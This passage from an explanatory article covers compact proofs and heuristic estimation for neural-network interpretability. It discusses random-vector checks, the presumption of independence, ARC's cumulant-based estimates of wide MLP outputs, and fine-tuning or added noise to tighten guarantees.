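which has mean 0 and variance Σⱼ R[r,j]², the squared length of row r. Squaring this entry and averaging over many random vectors therefore estimates the squared length of the row. The gap between any two entries in a row is at most √2 times the row's length, so this also limits the row difference.

The checker can multiply x by the four remainders one after another, without forming R. With 120 random vectors, doubling each average gives upper bounds on the squared lengths of all 64 rows that hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. R has a Frobenius norm of about 12, so its rows have a root-mean-square length of 1.5. This bounds the row difference for a typical row by about 3, compared with the recursive bound of 97 for R. An entry of 10 would make its row's length at least 10, so the check would be very unlikely to miss it.

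In the Max-of-K model, using random vectors takes more work than multiplying out R. But with 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, about 225 vectors are enough to cover every row, and using them takes less than 1/100 of the work of computing the full table. The checker must draw the vectors after training has fixed the weights, and it can't keep redrawing them until the result looks good.

The method works only for products of matrices. With a ReLU between them, the response to random vectors no longer determines the response to other inputs.

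Allowing random checks also raises the baseline an explanation has to beat. If a network answers 1,000 random inputs correctly, its accuracy is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and showing this requires no knowledge of how the network works. A randomized proof of average accuracy would have to improve on that, which is much harder than beating the straight line for deterministic proofs. Gross told Filan that compressing a probabilistic computation might give different results from compressing a proof, and wanted to see the trade-off measured.

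### The presumption of independence

A heuristic estimate replaces the worst case with a best guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians and physicists often use informally. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, the default estimate for the average of their product is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

Finding a relationship between X and Y can overturn this default. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate for the chance that x and x + 1 are both prime is 1/ln² N, which would imply infinitely many such pairs. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. For x and x + 2, the known corrections together raise the default estimate by only about 30%.

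The default can also fail in a small logic circuit. In one of their examples, two gates each output 1 on 3/8 of the inputs, and the circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of the gates does. If the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 on 30/64 of the inputs, or about 47%. But the gates share an input, and the true figure is 25%.

For a noise matrix like R, the default assumption is that the unexplained terms are uncorrelated. This gives the same estimate as assuming random signs, and that estimate was close to the actual size of R's entries.

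A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, which settles the question. A heuristic estimator always gives a number based on the arguments it has received so far, and later arguments can change that number. Even a valid argument can make the estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C can each be 1 or −1, so the default estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. Christiano and colleagues concede that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them.

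They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and its estimates should be consistent with proofs. In 2022, they knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

Gross described combining the two approaches by proving what one can about the structured parts of a network and estimating the rest with heuristics or sampling.

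### Estimating a network's output without running it

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that has since tried to make such estimates competitive with sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the "matching sampling principle". Under this principle, every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate average outputs at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same compute. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalizing from observed outputs.

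Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm tracks cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates how each weight matrix and activation function changes them, dropping those above a chosen order. The mean it calculates at the last layer is its estimate of the expected output.

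On ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

The advantage is especially large for rare events. Estimating a probability from N samples is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It beat the other methods tested down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods that use a network's internals also beat naive sampling in earlier work on more complex models.

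These estimates lack the guarantee of a proof. The theorem by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues bounds the squared error averaged over random weights, so the error for any particular network could be larger. Running the algorithm again doesn't reduce the chance of a large error, because that chance comes from the weights and the algorithm gives the same answer each time. A checker that uses random vectors makes the random choices itself, so it can reduce the failure probability by using more vectors.

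In a compact proof, a false explanation can only loosen the bound, but it could make ARC's estimate wrong because ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the algorithm that produces the explanation observes the whole training process, because the explanation can then include facts about the weights that nobody could check quickly afterwards.

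Trained networks remain the main obstacle. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. This may be because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. They suggest splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part, much as the Max-of-K proofs separate the main attention pattern from the remainder. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction.

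Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves simple math problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

### Changing the network

Gross doesn't expect useful compact proofs about unaltered deployed models, but told Filan that proofs might be feasible where the stakes justify altering a model to fit a partial explanation.

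Shrinking the remainders would tighten the bound quickly, because the bound is a product of their norms. In the Max-of-K model, multiplying the Frobenius norms of the four remainders gives a row-difference bound of 2,732, while increasing a token by one raises its attention score by about 7. If fine-tuning shrank each remainder to 22% of its size, the bound would fall to 6.4, and a very quick check could show that the model attends more to a 40 than to a 39.

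However, two of these remainders come from the embeddings and contain information that the network needs for copying. If fine-tuning left them unchanged, it would have to shrink the query and key remainders to 5% of their size to get a similar bound. This may be possible, since attention needs little more than each token's size.

Fine-tuning can't remove the interference in the copying itself. The Welch bound shows that among 64 directions in 32 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.126. Setting every overlap to zero would leave room for only 32 tokens. Fine-tuning could at most move the interference to where it does less harm, or arrange the directions systematically so that the interference is easier to bound.

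The published results come from related problems. The interaction penalty in *Interactions between crosscoder features* changes only the crosscoder, so it doesn't test whether fine-tuning makes a model easier to prove things about. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a case study on textures, starts from weights that implement a known algorithm and restricts how far fine-tuning can move them. The less they move, the tighter its statistical bound on the gap between performance on training data and on new data. A compact proof could instead use the distance from the original weights to bound the noise.

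*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) suggests how much a verifier could gain if there were no noise. For a transformer 12 units wide with one attention head, exact certification over all token sequences took 31 seconds. When the embeddings could also shift by up to 0.005, the verifier timed out. This noise was in the inputs rather than left over in the weights, but the verifier still had to allow for every value the noise could take.

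#### Adding noise on purpose

Another proposal is to add random noise to a network's activations during training, so that the network can't rely on anything much smaller than the noise. If the noise stays on after training, it also bounds the effect of unexplained terms. Suppose the network adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to an activation, and an unexplained term shifts that activation by 0.1. The distributions with and without the shift overlap by 96%, so the term can change the probability of a right answer by at most 4 percentage points. Later layers can't raise this limit, however nonlinear they are, so it avoids the compounding that makes other bounds too loose to be useful.

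The checker still needs a norm bound on the unexplained terms at the point where the noise enters. If 100 numbers each shift by 0.1, the total shift has length 1 and the limit rises to 38 points. More noise would lower the limit but could also make the network less accurate.

If the noise is added only during training, this guarantee no longer holds. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 1,000 dimensions has a length of about 3.2, but its component along any given direction is typically about 0.1. A network that tolerates such noise could still fail if an unexplained term of length 3.2 pointed in a direction that strongly affects the output.

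*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a related method, randomized smoothing, to certify that the parts of the network an explanation picks out stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. This makes the explanation more stable but doesn't bound the network's performance.

Where guarantees matter most, Gross would go further and keep the large model out of the critical system. An AI could instead write a simpler program to do the job, and the proof would be about that program.

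### Is the worst case the right target?

Gross favors proofs partly because weaker statements can miss what matters. A proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" also rules out attacks that let an outsider run arbitrary code, because such code could print a document. Showing that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule them out. Proofs also remain reliable when an optimizer searches for flattering explanations, while heuristic estimates may not, because misleading arguments can usually be found.

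A bound on average accuracy offers less protection than this suggests, because the failures that matter most could all be among the inputs it doesn't cover.

Worst-case bounds can also greatly exaggerate a risk. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

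Without assuming independence, a proof can guarantee only that the probability is at most one in a million, because all three conditions might have the same cause. This bound is a trillion times higher than the heuristic estimate, which is correct if the conditions are independent but too low by that factor if they share a cause.

The choice therefore depends on how likely errors are to line up. They could line up if training favored weights whose errors reinforce each other, or if someone tampered with the network. In the Max-of-K model, they line up slightly more than they would by chance, but far less than the recursive bound has to allow for.
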